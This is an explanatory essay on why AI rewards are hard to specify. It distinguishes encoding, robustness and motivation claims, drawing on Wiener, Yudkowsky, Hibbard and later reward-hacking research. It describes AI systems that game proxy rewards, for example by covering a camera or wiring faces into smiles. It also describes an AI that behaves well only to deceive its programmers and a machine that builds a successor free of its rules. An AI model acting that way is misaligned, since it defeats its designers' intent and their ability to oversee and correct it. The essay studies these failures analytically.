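# Why rewards are hard to specify: how the explanation moved from encoding human values to surviving optimization

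## Three different reasons a reward can be hard to specify

Reward specification means turning what people want from an AI system into a score that training or planning then tries to maximize. It is a central problem in AI alignment, the field that studies how to make AI systems do what their designers intend. Writers have called it hard since 1960, but for different reasons. Many early writers stressed that human values are too complex to write down, while many later ones stressed that a serviceable score, whatever it represents, becomes unreliable when a powerful system optimizes it. Since 2019, much work has also addressed a separate worry, that training on a faultless score may still produce a system that pursues something else.

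### Rewards, policies and optimizers

A reward function is a rule that gives a number to what a system does or brings about. A chess program might receive 1 for a win and 0 for anything else; a warehouse robot might receive a point for each parcel it delivers. In reinforcement learning the system acts, the reward function scores the result, and a learning algorithm adjusts the system so that behavior with a high score becomes more likely. Nobody shows the system the correct action. What it learns is a policy: a rule that assigns to each situation an action, or a probability for each possible action. Researchers usually rate a policy π by its expected return,

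J(π) = E[r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …]

where r₀, r₁ and so on are the rewards at successive steps, γ is a number between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less, and E stands for the average over chance events. Designers who work this way need to say only what they want achieved, and can leave the how to the learning algorithm. The price is that the policy with the highest return may be one that no designer imagined.

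The older literature is mostly about utility functions, which score whole outcomes. The agent it describes is usually a planner that calculates the utility of each available outcome and acts to bring about the best one. For the question of whether the score is the right one, a utility function and a reward function are the same kind of object. The difference matters when we ask what a trained system is trying to achieve, because a planner computes its utility function every time it acts, but a trained network may never compute its reward.

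*Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger et al., 2019) defines an optimizer as a system that searches through possible outputs, plans or policies for those that score high on an objective it explicitly represents. A planning program fits this definition, and so does a learning algorithm, which searches through the possible settings of a network. A bottle cap doesn't, even though it keeps water in the bottle very well, because its designer did the searching. In ordinary usage, a strong optimizer finds higher-scoring candidates than a weak one.

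A proxy is a reward that a computer can calculate and that stands in for what the designers want. *Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) describes a few self-driving cars that help regulate traffic among human drivers. The designers want short commutes for everyone. They might reasonably reward average speed instead, because higher speeds and shorter commutes go together in ordinary traffic.

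### The encoding, robustness and motivation claims

According to the encoding claim, rewards are hard to specify because human values are too complex to put into a form a machine can use. People care about many things, weigh them differently in different circumstances, and cannot list them all. A reward with this problem will score even ordinary outcomes wrongly.

The robustness claim is that rewards are hard to specify because a proxy that is accurate on ordinary cases fails on the cases a strong optimizer finds. This can happen even if human values are not complex, since a simple goal and an imperfect sensor are enough. The claim is related to Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure stops tracking what it measured once people make it a target. Later writers divided Goodhart's law into four variants.

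The motivation claim is that even a correct reward does not guarantee that the trained system will aim at it. Any fault would then lie in how the reward shapes the system's aims, so improving the reward's content could not fix it.

Hubinger and colleagues draw a different, widely used distinction between outer and inner alignment. The outer alignment problem is the gap between the designers' intention and the training objective, and the inner alignment problem is the gap between the training objective and the trained system's objective. The motivation claim concerns the inner gap. The encoding and robustness claims both concern the outer gap, so these terms don't distinguish them. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) separates goal misspecification from goal misgeneralization and adds that both can happen at once, but its "misspecification" likewise covers both a value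 the designers forgot and a sensor that has been fooled.

Most texts run two or three of the claims together, often within a paragraph. Laidlaw and colleagues first explain that rewards are hard to design by hand because real situations are ambiguous and complex, and in the next sentence that learned rewards often fail outside the range of behavior in their training data. The one is a remark about encoding, the other about robustness. Lecture notes by Van Roy (2025), *Reward Learning*, retell the story of King Midas, whose wish for a golden touch turns his food and his daughter to gold. Van Roy presents it as a case of reward misspecification and gives the name reward hacking to the phenomenon. Reward hacking usually means getting a high reward in a way that defeats the reward's purpose, and the label does not say whether the king forgot to mention his daughter or whether an otherwise sound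 wish gave way under a literal-minded genie. ("Value capture" is not another name for any of this: the philosopher C. Thi Nguyen (2024), in *Value Capture*, uses it for people who adopt a simplified metric, such as a Fitbit's step count, as their own value.)

### One office robot, three failures

*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah et al., 2016) illustrates accident risks with an imaginary robot that cleans an office. The robot might knock over a vase because that lets it clean faster. If it is rewarded for an office free of messes, it might disable its own vision so that it finds none. The paper puts both failures under one heading, the wrong objective function, but an example with invented numbers shows why they are worth separating. Suppose the robot has four plans, and the true value of each is what the people in the office would give it if they understood all its consequences.

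| Plan | True value | Hand-written reward | Learned reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tidy carefully | 8 | 8 | 7.6 |
| Tidy fast and break a vase | 3 | 10 | 3.4 |
| Do nothing | 0 | 0 | 0.2 |
| Cover the camera | −2 | 0 | 12 |

The hand-written reward counts messes removed. Fast tidying removes ten but breaks the vase, and careful tidying removes eight, so a robot that maximizes this reward tidies fast. Even a robot that can only compare these two everyday ways of tidying will make this mistake, because the reward has no term for breakages. The designer can add one, but Amodei and colleagues pointed out that there may be many different kinds of "vase", such as an electrical socket the robot could short or a wall it could damage, and that penalizing each in advance may not be feasible. A reward that covers one aspect of a large environment gives no weight to the rest. This is a small example of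 the encoding claim, which is stronger the longer the list of missing terms is.

Leaving a term out of a reward does not always do harm. In *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022) consider a robot that cleans an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each worth 1. A reward that counts the attic and the bedroom but omits the kitchen never ranks a worse plan above a better one, although it sometimes ties plans of different worth. A reward that counts only the attic ranks cleaning the attic above cleaning both the bedroom and the kitchen, which together are worth twice as much. Their rule of thumb is that designers can leave details out as long as those details, taken together, matter less than any single detail they keep. That may be manageable for one household robot, but the encoding claim in effect assumes that it is not manageable for human values at large.

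The learned reward in the table comes from a neural network trained to predict people's ratings of the first three plans. Such a network is called a reward model, and it is the central component of reinforcement learning from human feedback. It learned that broken vases are bad, and its scores for the rated plans are all within 0.4 of the true values. Nobody rated the plan that covers the camera. If the network scores the camera's pictures, that plan gets 12 because a black picture shows no mess. Amodei and colleagues warned that a learned reward with very many inputs might take pathologically high values for some combinations of them.

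The error matters more when the robot searches more widely. A robot that considers only the three familiar plans tidies carefully, for a true value of 8, while one that searches more widely finds the camera plan and ends at −2. Better optimization of the same reward therefore gives a worse result, as expected under the robustness claim. The hand-written reward already fails under the narrower search, and because it gives the camera plan 0, the wider search doesn't make its result any worse.

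The formal definitions of reward hacking apply to both rewards. Skalse and colleagues call two reward functions hackable if there are policies π and π′ such that

J₁(π) < J₁(π′) and J₂(π) > J₂(π′),

that is, if the proxy and the true reward rank some pair of policies in opposite orders. Careful and fast tidying are such a pair for the hand-written reward (8 against 10, where the truth is 8 against 3). Careful tidying and the covered camera are such a pair for the learned one.

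Laidlaw and colleagues define hacking more strictly. The proxy must correlate with the true reward on the behavior of a base policy, meaning some ordinary way of acting, and optimizing the proxy must yield less true reward than the base policy does. If ordinary behavior consists of the three rated plans in equal shares, its average true value is about 3.7. The broken vase (3) and the covered camera (−2) both fall below that, so both count as hacking. The two cases differ in their correlations. On ordinary behavior, the hand-written reward correlates with true value at about 0.65, which makes it a rough guide at best, while the learned reward correlates at above 0.99. If all four plans are weighted equally, the learned reward's correlation drops to about −0.08.

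Under the motivation claim, the robot can break the vase even if its reward is perfect, meaning equal to the true value in every case. If it trains only in offices that contain nothing breakable, where fast tidying is harmless, it learns to tidy fast. When it is then moved to an office with a vase, it breaks the vase. The reward function would have scored careful tidying higher, but training is over and the robot's policy doesn't use that score. The hand-written reward led to the same accident, so an observer could not tell from the broken vase alone which explanation was right.

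Hubinger and colleagues described a hypothetical case of this kind. An agent learns to reach doors in mazes where every door is red, and in a maze with blue doors it may head for red objects instead. *Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) demonstrated such cases in experiments. In one, an agent earned reward for visiting colored spheres in the right order, and during training it could follow an expert bot that knew the order. When the researchers swapped in a bot that visited the spheres in a wrong order, the agent kept following and losing reward, although it could observe the losses. In another experiment, the agent earned a point for each apple, lost one for each collision with a monster, and could pick up shields. During 25-step training runs, monsters were almost always present and shields were useful. In 200-step tests, the agent often destroyed all the monsters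 and then kept collecting shields it no longer needed, so it collected fewer apples.

Shah and colleagues define a system's behavior as consistent with a goal if the system does well at the corresponding task. Saying that an agent in these experiments is "aiming at" something therefore implies nothing about its desires or inner representations. A correct reward can still fail to produce the intended behavior, but more varied training sometimes prevents this. For example, an agent trained on runs of 100 steps, which therefore encountered situations without monsters, behaved correctly.

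Turner (2022), in *Reward is not the optimization target*, took the motivation claim further and denied that reward is a kind of utility function. In the training methods Turner discusses, reward strengthens whatever computations led to the rewarded action. If a person presses a reward button each time a robot bins some trash, training will probably produce a robot that bins trash but has no particular reason to want the button pressed. Turner argues that although training selects for systems that get a lot of reward, it selects just as strongly for everything that accompanied reward in training. For example, if the goal was always the only red object, training also selected for reaching red objects.

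### What would count as evidence

The way to test the encoding claim is to check how well a system judges ordinary outcomes, including many that no designer listed. For example, Amodei and colleagues wanted their robot to treat a stray candy wrapper differently from a stray cellphone. If a system gets thousands of such cases right, that counts against the encoding claim, because the values have evidently reached a form a machine can use, even if nobody wrote them down. It doesn't count against the robustness claim, because the learned reward in the table would also score well on the same test.

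To test the robustness claim, researchers have to optimize a proxy hard while measuring the true objective independently. If the proxy remains good, that is evidence against the claim, at least up to that level of optimization. A failure supports the claim only if the proxy was good to begin with. Laidlaw and colleagues give the extreme example of a proxy that is the negative of the true reward. Optimizing it also makes things worse, but nobody would describe it as a good proxy that failed.

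Theory partly supports the robustness claim. Skalse and colleagues proved that, across all policies, including those that act partly at random, a proxy that never reverses the true reward's ranking of two policies must either rank every policy exactly as the true reward does or rank them all equal. This makes nearly every imperfect proxy hackable. But the theorem shows only that a reversed pair exists, and the researchers stress that this is far from a guarantee that training will find it. For any finite set of policies that differ in behavior, some imperfect proxies never reverse a ranking. Experiments are therefore needed to determine how much optimization a given proxy can withstand.

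The same paper argues that a reward for a narrow task is itself a proxy for people's broader values, so by its theorem an optimizer could exploit the reward. This suggests that a reward must encode those broader values or run that risk. The paper advises against strong conclusions because its definition is so strict, but the argument shows how a result about robustness can lead back to the problem of encoding values.

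Neither test settles the motivation claim. A robot might describe the value of every plan correctly but act on something else, and a proxy that holds up under optimization in one setting doesn't show what the robot will pursue in another. Evidence on motivation requires a reward known to be correct during training, a changed situation afterwards, and competent pursuit of the wrong thing. Competence rules out mere breakdown. When Shah and colleagues turned the sphere-visiting agent's view upside down, it got stuck near the top of the map, which they count as a loss of ability rather than a wrong goal.

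When a system cheats on a task, as when one breaks the vase, the behavior alone doesn't reveal its cause. The post *confusion around the term reward hacking* distinguishes exploiting a faulty reward during training from gaming a task. It warns against inferring from a gamed task that the system exploited a faulty training reward, since a well-specified reward might also have taught the system a persistence that later leads it to cheat.

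## Genies, wishes and the complexity of human values, 1960 to 2009

Long before AI alignment became a field, Norbert Wiener, the mathematician who founded cybernetics, warned that a machine might carry out an instruction and still defeat its purpose. He gave the warning in a December 1959 lecture, which *Science* printed the following May as *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (1960). His main example was a program that learned to play checkers. It scored each possible move by weighing factors such as pieces gained and mobility. Periodically, it reviewed the record of past games and changed the weights to those that best matched the wins. After 10 to 20 hours of this, it could beat the person who had programmed it. The programmer had defined what counted as winning but could no longer foresee how the program would achieve it.

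Wiener then imagined a learning machine that decides when to push the button in a nuclear war. It would have to learn from a war game, because enough real wars to train it would probably wipe out humanity. Wiener wrote that if the game's rules for victory differ from what we want for our country, the machine may well find a policy that wins "a nominal victory on points" but sacrifices everything we care about, including national survival.

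In a lower-stakes example, someone programs a bottle factory for maximum productivity, and the owner goes bankrupt because the factory keeps making bottles for six months after it should have stopped. The owner presumably has a simple goal, profit, and output serves it well as long as the bottles sell. Productivity is therefore a good proxy for profit at ordinary volumes but becomes ruinous beyond them, as the robustness claim would predict. Wiener's tales of magic, where the powers that grant wishes are "literal-minded", are closer to cases of a forgotten value. In W. W. Jacobs's "The Monkey's Paw", a father wishes for £200 and receives it as a consolation payment from the factory whose machinery has just killed his son.

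Wiener warns in the article's best-known sentence that if we use a machine we cannot interfere with once it has started, because it acts too fast for us to gather the facts, then "we had better be quite sure" that its purpose is the one we really desire and not "a colorful imitation of it". Much of the article is about this inability to interfere. Wiener compares the supervisor of a fast machine to a patient with ataxia, who has healthy muscles but can't stand up because the brain receives no signal about where the limbs are. An off switch is little help to a supervisor who learns too late that it was needed. On this account, a wrong purpose in a slow machine would be much less dangerous, since the owner could notice and correct it.

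Wiener never wrote that human purposes are too complex to state. He came closest to the encoding claim when he remarked that bad results will follow if communication about the purpose "is incomplete", which may be as true of a simple purpose as of an elaborate one. The war game and the bottle factory fit the robustness claim better, because in both a competent machine does well by its own score. The 2013 post *Norbert Wiener's paper "Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation"* on LessWrong, an online forum where people discuss AI risk, quoted the war game and the sorcerer's apprentice for their strong overlap with the forum's themes. Many of those themes came from Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher at the Singularity Institute (later the Machine Intelligence Research Institute).

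### The Outcome Pump

In *The Hidden Complexity of Wishes* (2007), Yudkowsky replaced the genie with a device that has no mind at all. The Outcome Pump contains a tiny time machine that resets time unless a specified outcome occurs. If a user specifies heads and flips a coin, the user will see heads, because every future with tails resets. The user can also give each outcome its own reset probability. If p(x) is the ordinary probability of an outcome x and r(x) its reset probability, the chance that the user ends up with x is

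P(x) = p(x)(1 − r(x)) / Σ p(y)(1 − r(y)),

where the sum runs over all possible outcomes y. Yudkowsky's example sets the reset probability at 99% for heads and 1% for tails, which moves the odds from 1:1 to 99:1 in favor of tails. To get as much as possible of something, the user lets the reset probability fall as the amount rises. Yudkowsky calls the rule that assigns these probabilities the "future function", and it plays the part of a reward function.

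In the story, you are in a wheelchair outside a burning building and your elderly mother is inside. The pump does not understand English, but it has 3D scanners and pattern-matching software. You hold up a photograph of your mother's head and shoulders, have the software select the rest of her body, and define the future function so that the chance of a reset falls as her distance from the center of the building increases. When you press Enter, the gas main explodes and throws her broken body high into the air. Yudkowsky notes that this outcome "scores very high in the defined future function".

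A person who is farther from a burning building is usually safer, so distance is a reasonable measure of safety. How badly it fails depends on how strongly the pump favors greater distances. In an example with invented numbers, without the pump there is 1 chance in 100 that a neighbor carries your mother 20 meters from the center, and 1 in 1,000,000 that an explosion throws her 100 meters. If a future's chance of escaping a reset is proportional to the distance, the rescue is still 2,000 times as likely as the explosion. If that chance instead grows tenfold with every ten meters, the explosion becomes 10,000 times as likely as the rescue. The wish is equally wrong in both settings, since both rank the two futures in the same order, but only the steeper one makes the fatal explosion more likely than the rescue.

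The pump also has an Emergency Regret Button. Every future function automatically gives a reset probability of nearly 1 to any future in which the user presses the button, so the pump should avoid outcomes that would upset the user enough to press it. In the essay's example, a burning beam crushes the user just as they start to reach for the button. The safeguard fails because it detects regret only through a button press, which a dead user can't make. It would fail even if human values were simple, which makes it the essay's clearest example of the robustness claim.

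Yudkowsky next tries to patch the wish. If you forbid futures that scatter the building's materials over too large a volume, your mother falls from a second-story window and breaks her neck. A longer wish would also have to rule out the walls crumbling, which would leave the building without an inside, and a rescue worker carrying out her body after the fire. Forbidding each bad event means writing down your judgment of every possible course of events, one at a time. Yudkowsky compares this to programming arithmetic by listing sums.

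You wanted your mother to go on living. But you also care about her health and state of mind, so a fireman who leads her out is better than a giant purple monster that carries her off, though the monster is still better than leaving her in the fire. A wormhole that takes her to a desert island is better than death but worse than a life among her friends. The essay also asks whether her life is worth the family dog's, a convicted murderer's, or every copy of a Bach fugue, and whether it is worth rescuing only her head if a cryonics team is waiting outside to freeze it. Yudkowsky concludes that "there is no safe wish smaller than an entire human morality."

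That sentence is the encoding claim in its strongest form, but Yudkowsky justifies it with a fact about optimizers. "You cannot predict, in advance, which of your values will be needed", because you cannot foresee which route the genie will take. A nuclear weapon would increase the distance even more effectively, a more powerful genie could throw the body out of the Solar System, and a more intelligent one would do something nobody has thought of. Yudkowsky distinguishes genies that "aren't very powerful or intelligent" from those for which no wish is safe. If a genie can only choose between the door and the window, a wish that mentions doors and windows may be enough. The whole of morality becomes necessary only as the genie's options increase, so in this essay the encoding claim depends on something very like the robustness claim.

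### The argument from description length

Yudkowsky put the encoding claim in terms of Kolmogorov complexity. The Kolmogorov complexity K(x) of a string x is the length of the shortest program that prints x and then stops. A million digits of π have low complexity, because a short program can calculate them. A record of a million coin flips almost certainly has a complexity of about a million bits, because no program much shorter than the record will reproduce it. Changing the programming language changes K(x) by at most a constant that does not depend on x. Yudkowsky grants that a brain is "not infinitely complicated", so some finite message would describe all the judgments a person would make, but adds that being finite "does not make it small".

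The argument is that a powerful genie may take any of a vast number of paths, so a safe wish has to specify how the wisher would rank them. This amounts to describing all the wisher's judgments. Even the shortest such description is long, so no short wish is safe.

The evidence that the description is long consists of the dog, the fugue, the frozen head and similar cases. But a short rule can produce a long list of cases, as in Yudkowsky's comparison with arithmetic, where a few lines of code generate an endless list of sums. Nor can anyone settle the question by measurement, because no general procedure computes K. The argument therefore relies on a further premise, which Yudkowsky states: the many things we value "are not reducible to valuing happiness or valuing reproductive fitness". This premise is hard to dispute as a description of the judgments people actually make, though a philosopher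 who holds that only happiness matters would reject part of it as a theory of what is good.

A machine that already has a detailed model of people is a harder test for the argument. What matters then is the conditional complexity K(V | M), the length of the shortest program that prints the values V when it can consult the model M for free. Apart from a small correction,

K(V) ≤ K(M) + K(V | M).

If almost all the information in V is also in M, then K(V) can be enormous while K(V | M) is tiny. It might take a billion bits to describe human values from scratch but only a thousand to pick them out of a good model of people, much as a page number picks out a long passage in a book. Programmers therefore don't necessarily have to write a long description themselves, but the information still has to get into whatever the machine maximizes. Yes-or-no examples can supply some of it, at most one bit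 each, and a model of people might supply the rest. Yudkowsky allows for this in his essay, where he writes that if a genie shares all your standards of judgment, it is enough to say "I wish for you to do what I should wish for".

The difficulty that remains is not one of length. A good model of people contains a great deal besides their values, such as what they say they want, what would make them press a button, and what a clever speaker could talk them into. These agree with their values in most everyday situations and diverge when a system is able to deceive or pressure people. A short pointer can therefore pick out the wrong one of these and pass every ordinary test, which is again a problem of robustness. Nor does information help if the machine makes no use of it in choosing. The pump's scanners cover the immediate surroundings, and so cover a brain that holds every judgment the wish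 left out, but the pump goes on maximizing distance. (A preface that Yudkowsky added in May 2024 likewise ties the complexity to what a machine must be made to want, as opposed to what it can predict.)

### Hibbard's proposal to reward machines for human happiness

Before the wishes essay, Bill Hibbard, a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin, had proposed having machines learn the missing information in a 2001 article, "Super-intelligent machines". He wanted to protect people by giving machines emotions in place of laws. Simple machines would first learn to recognize happiness and unhappiness in human faces, voices and body language. Designers would then "hard-wire the result of this learning" into more complex machines as their basic values, so that human happiness reinforced their behavior and unhappiness discouraged it. In today's vocabulary, the first stage produces a reward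 model and the second trains a system on it. The main difference is that current reward models learn from people's comparisons of behavior rather than from signs of emotion.

Yudkowsky criticized Hibbard's proposal in a chapter that he circulated as a draft in 2006 and published in *Global Catastrophic Risks* (2008), edited by Bostrom and Ćirković. The chapter distinguishes "philosophical failure", in which someone sets out to build the wrong thing, from "technical failure", in which the code doesn't do what its programmers think it will. His example of philosophical failure is someone programming an AI to bring about their favorite political system. His example of technical failure is Hibbard's proposal, so under his classification its flaw was not a poor theory of what people value.

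In the chapter, Yudkowsky explains technical failure with a story he warns may be apocryphal. Army researchers trained a neural network to detect camouflaged tanks, using 50 photographs with tanks and 50 without. It then sorted another 100 photographs perfectly, but in the Pentagon's tests it did no better than chance. The researchers had photographed the tanks on cloudy days and the empty forest on sunny ones, so the network had learned to recognize the weather. Yudkowsky asks whether a network that had learned to recognize smiling people might likewise accept a tiny picture of a smiley face. If so, a superintelligence whose values were defined by that network might fill the galaxy with molecular smiley faces.

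In *Magical Categories* (2008), Yudkowsky set out the problem as a small set of labeled examples, simplified in the table below. The machine trains on the first two rows and encounters the others only after it has become superintelligent.

| Items | Label in training | Concept the designers want | Another concept that fits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three human smiles | yes | yes | yes |
| Frowns, cats, a boat, a car | no | no | no |
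| A new human smile | none | yes | yes |
| Molecular smiley faces | none | no | yes |
| Galaxies, nanofactories | none | no | no |

Both concepts fit all the labels, so the labels can't determine which one the machine learns. That depends on its inductive bias, its built-in tendency to generalize in some ways and not others. To show how much depends on this bias, Yudkowsky counted the possible concepts for classifying black-and-white images 256 pixels on a side. Each image has 65,536 pixels, so there are 2^65,536 possible images. A concept includes or excludes each of them, so there are 2^(2^65,536) possible concepts. A learner with no bias would need a label for every possible image.

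This calculation is correct, but it applies equally to tanks, cats and smiles, and learning systems do recognize cats. It shows that a learner needs a suitable bias and leaves open whether learners can have one that suits human values. Yudkowsky addressed that question with a separate argument. We don't count a molecular smiley face as a real smile, and he argued that the boundary of this category "depends sensitively on your complicated values". New technology also raises new moral questions. Yudkowsky mentions Terri Schiavo, a severely brain-damaged American woman whose life support became the subject of a national dispute. An AI could study any number of pictures of living and dead people from ancient Greece without learning whether switching off her life support would be murder, because nobody in ancient Greece was on life support and the labels did not reflect the relevant considerations.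 This is the encoding claim restated for machines that learn, and Yudkowsky described the task as one of "communication", the word Wiener had used.

The essay mocks the hope that a simple learned category can do the work of an AI. It compares this to making a chess player by training a neural network on winning and losing sequences of moves, an approach that people in the 1950s thought might work but that failed. The comparison is less convincing now that the strongest chess programs judge positions with neural networks. But chess is a favorable case because the rules determine the result of every finished game.

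### Hibbard's reply

Hibbard (2006), in an email headed *Re: Two draft papers*, complained that the draft attributed to him a kind of neural network he had never proposed. He argued that by the time anyone could build a superintelligence, it would be possible to build a system that recognized human expressions better than any person, and that such a system would not mistake a molecular picture for a face. He also pointed out that the 2001 design was out of date, because a 2004 paper had replaced the fixed recognizer with two learning processes that never stop. One learns to recognize people and their happiness, and is reinforced by people's agreement. The other learns how to act, and is reinforced by the happiness that the first process recognizes.

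Yudkowsky replied the next day that extra intelligence would not help. He argued that a tank classifier the size of a galaxy would also have learned to detect the weather, which is foolish only relative to what the programmers intended. Early in its development, the AI can't make molecular smiley faces, so nobody teaches it that they don't count. Once it can make them, it can make so many that they outweigh any frowns from its programmers.

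Hibbard withdrew the idea of fixed, hard-wired recognition, but also presented a dilemma in the email of June 7. If reinforcement learning must fail to produce intelligence, the machine is no threat. If it can produce intelligence and still fail at friendliness, the critic should show this for a strong design. Hibbard listed some features of such a design. It would keep relearning how to recognize people and emotions, predict what gives each person long-term happiness, average happiness over people so that it gains nothing by changing their number, and weight unhappiness more heavily than happiness. Hibbard made the objection most sharply in *Reply to AIRisk* (2006), arguing that Yudkowsky's scenario assumes an AI intelligent enough to control the galaxy but too unintelligent to tell a smiley face from a person.

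Yudkowsky's second reply, of June 12, distinguished telling two things apart from classifying them as the designers hope, which this objection treats as one ability. A superintelligence can tell a smiley face from a human smile, he argued, just as any program can tell two photographs apart by comparing their pixels. The important question is whether it will "*classify*" them as the designers hope, and the pictures don't contain that information. A 2013 post made a related point in its title, "The genie knows, but doesn't care". Hibbard's answer of June 15 accepted the word "classify" and appealed to consensus. He wrote that people agree almost unanimously that a molecular smiley face is not a human being, and that a sufficiently intelligent mind will learn to classify as they do "if its reinforcement value for learning classifications is to agree with humans".

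Yudkowsky has the stronger argument about Hibbard's 2001 design. Hibbard's recognizer would finish learning before the complex machine became intelligent, and the design includes no way for the machine's later knowledge to correct it. An AI could therefore know exactly what a human smile is and still receive its reward from a recognizer that misidentifies smiles.

The 2004 design is harder to dismiss, because people could correct mistakes as they came up. Hibbard's argument is that a machine will learn people's categories if it tries to agree with them. But a reinforcement process needs some signal that counts as agreement, and a powerful system might produce that signal without the people. Yudkowsky's example was a horde of molecular loudspeakers chirping approval. The design is also weak because, in the 2004 paper's wording as Hibbard quoted it, agreement comes from the "currently recognized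 set of humans". If the recognizer starts to count something else as human, that thing's agreement counts too. Hibbard did have a fair complaint, though. Yudkowsky dismissed the list of stronger features as "rearranging deck chairs on the Titanic" and never worked through what a system with all of them would do.

### A wrong concept and a right one at the extreme

Almost all of Yudkowsky's argument with Hibbard is about a machine that has learned the wrong concept. Near the end of *Magical Categories*, however, Yudkowsky supposes that the AI's concept covers exactly the facial expressions that Hibbard would call smiles. While the AI is weak, it can get smiles only by pleasing its programmers, so it seems to work. Once it is powerful enough, it would "rip off your face, wire it into a permanent smile" and make copies.

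The molecular smiley faces and the wired face are different failures. Mistaking a molecular smiley face for a human smile is an error that a better recognizer would not make, so Hibbard's promise of superhuman recognition addresses it. Better recognition doesn't help with the wired face, because the recognizer is already right that the face is smiling. That failure occurs because smiles stand in for happiness only as long as nobody can manufacture them. Hibbard's 2001 proposal differs slightly from a perfect smile detector, though, since he wanted to reward happiness and use smiles as evidence of it. The stronger design, which models each person's long-term happiness, would have no obvious reason to prefer a wired face unless it too measured happiness by some outward sign.

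Both failures fit the robustness claim, because in both the reward is accurate during development and fails when the system becomes more capable. Yudkowsky states this most clearly in his chapter in Bostrom and Ćirković's volume, where he calls such failures especially dangerous because they "appear to work within a fixed context, then fail when the context changes". He worries about a change that the AI itself brings about, by becoming able to create situations that its programmers never labeled. He also describes an optimization process as one that "hits small targets in large search spaces". This covers the other half of the robustness claim, that the search is strong enough to find the cases where the reward is wrong. All of this was in print eight years before Amodei and colleagues' cleaning robot example.

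A commenter on *Magical Categories* pointed out that the AI might behave well at first mainly to trick its programmers. If it valued only the number of smiles, the few it could get by pleasing them would be trivial compared with the number it could manufacture later.

### What a machine would have to capture

Three years before the wishes essay, Yudkowsky (2004) proposed in *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* that a machine's goal be based on people's volition rather than a list of values. In his example, Fred wants a diamond and asks for box A because he thinks the diamond is in it, but it is in box B. A helper who gives Fred box A does what he asked but doesn't help him. Fred's decision is for box A, but his volition, in Yudkowsky's sense, is for box B, because he would choose it if he knew the facts.

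Yudkowsky proposed that the first superintelligence should act on the coherent extrapolated volition of humankind, which is "our wish if we knew more, thought faster" and were more the people we wish we were. The last condition covers desires that people would rather not have. For example, Fred hates Steve and wants to kill him, but he believes that hatred is never a reason to kill and would be horrified by his desire once the hatred faded. Steve's death is therefore not part of Fred's volition. The extrapolation also includes how people would influence one another if they "had grown up farther together".

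People's extrapolated wishes may still be unpredictable, self-contradictory, or too remote for people today to understand, problems Yudkowsky called spread, muddle and distance. The machine would act only where many people's wishes agree, weighted by strength, so a strong and clear preference held by 10% of humanity might cancel a weak and muddled one held by 60%. It would need more agreement to cause a specific outcome than to prevent one. If the whole calculation became too chaotic, the machine should call a programmer or shut down rather than guess.

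This is a short pointer of the kind that the argument from description length allows. Programmers would specify a procedure, which Yudkowsky called a "dynamic", rather than write down human values themselves. The machine would apply the procedure to what it knew about people, possibly including complete readouts of their brains. Yudkowsky acknowledged that much of the procedure was missing. In his description, the machine takes in Fred's brain state, "does something complicated", and produces an account of what Fred wants. Calling a procedure volition-extrapolating does not make it so, because the same name could also be given to one that imagines Fred as a potted plant and interprets the waving of the leaves.

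Yudkowsky's name later became closely linked with the complexity of human values, but in 2004 he ranked choosing those values as less difficult than getting any chosen goal into a machine safely. His document divides the work into three tasks. Keeping a goal stable while an AI rewrites itself is "relatively straightforward" in theory, and choosing something good for the AI to do is of middling difficulty. "The hard part" is to design a goal framework that does not automatically wipe out humanity. Yudkowsky gives two examples of how it could. An AI whose goal is a reward button might fill the solar system with ever-larger representations of its total reward. An AI trained to make people smile "may acquire a utility function" that tiny smiley faces would satisfy. The button example belongs to the robustness claim. The smile example already contains the motivation claim, because the system is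 trained on one thing and acquires another goal.

In his essay "Value is Fragile", published in January 2009, Yudkowsky argued that a machine that captures human values but misses even one component can leave a future with almost nothing of worth in it. For example, a mind with nearly all of our values, but without our boredom with repetition, might find the single best experience and repeat it until the end of time. This is the encoding claim, since it concerns how many things a goal must include. It is stronger than the corresponding point in the wishes essay because it denies that a nearly complete description is nearly as good as a complete one.

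That conclusion depends on how values combine and on how much the optimizer can change. Suppose a planner divides 100 units of effort between pleasure p and novelty n, the true value of the result is √(pn), and the reward counts only pleasure. An even split has a value of 50. A weak planner that can shift only 10 units toward pleasure lowers the value to about 49, which hardly anyone would notice. A strong planner shifts everything to pleasure and lowers it to 0. If the true value were instead p + n, leaving novelty out of the reward would do no harm. Skalse and colleagues' cleaning robot can similarly ignore one room safely because the values of its rooms add up. Boredom is a persuasive example because pleasure without novelty seems worth so little, but it does not show that every human value combines with others this way. Even where one does, only a strong optimizer turns a small omission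 into a total loss.

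## From writing values down to having machines learn them, 2010 to 2017

In the 2000s, the case for the encoding claim consisted mostly of thought experiments such as the Outcome Pump. Over the following years, work on the claim grew into a research program, first at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), where Yudkowsky worked, and later among academic computer scientists. Most of these researchers assumed that nobody would ever write human values down in code, so they asked how a machine could learn them.

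### Moral theories in the hands of a literal machine

In *Intelligence Explosion and Machine Ethics*, Muehlhauser and Helm (2012) imagined a genie that will return in fifty years, collect a consistent set of moral principles and enforce them throughout the universe forever. The genie is powerful enough to use methods nobody expects, and it follows the principles literally, without adding common sense. Muehlhauser and Helm then imagined giving one moral theory after another to a machine with the same two properties.

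A machine that maximizes pleasure might fill its surroundings with tiny digital minds that repeat a single blissful experience. If its programmers define pleasure by the brain activity that adds a pleasant "gloss" to a sensation, it could alter people's brains until lying motionless on the ground felt as good as possible. A machine that minimizes human suffering would painlessly kill everyone. A machine that satisfies people's desires would find that each person's preferences are inconsistent and that different people's preferences conflict, so it could do better by rewiring everyone to want only to lie quietly on the ground. Adding rules doesn't solve the problem. The machine will treat rules outside its goals as obstacles and perhaps build a second machine without them, while rules within its goals require someone to define terms like "harm" and "human".

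The pleasure example supports the encoding claim, because the goal leaves out nearly everything else people care about. The desire example is closer to the robustness claim. A goal of satisfying all desires covers whatever people want, but it fails because a powerful enough machine can change the desires it uses to score itself.

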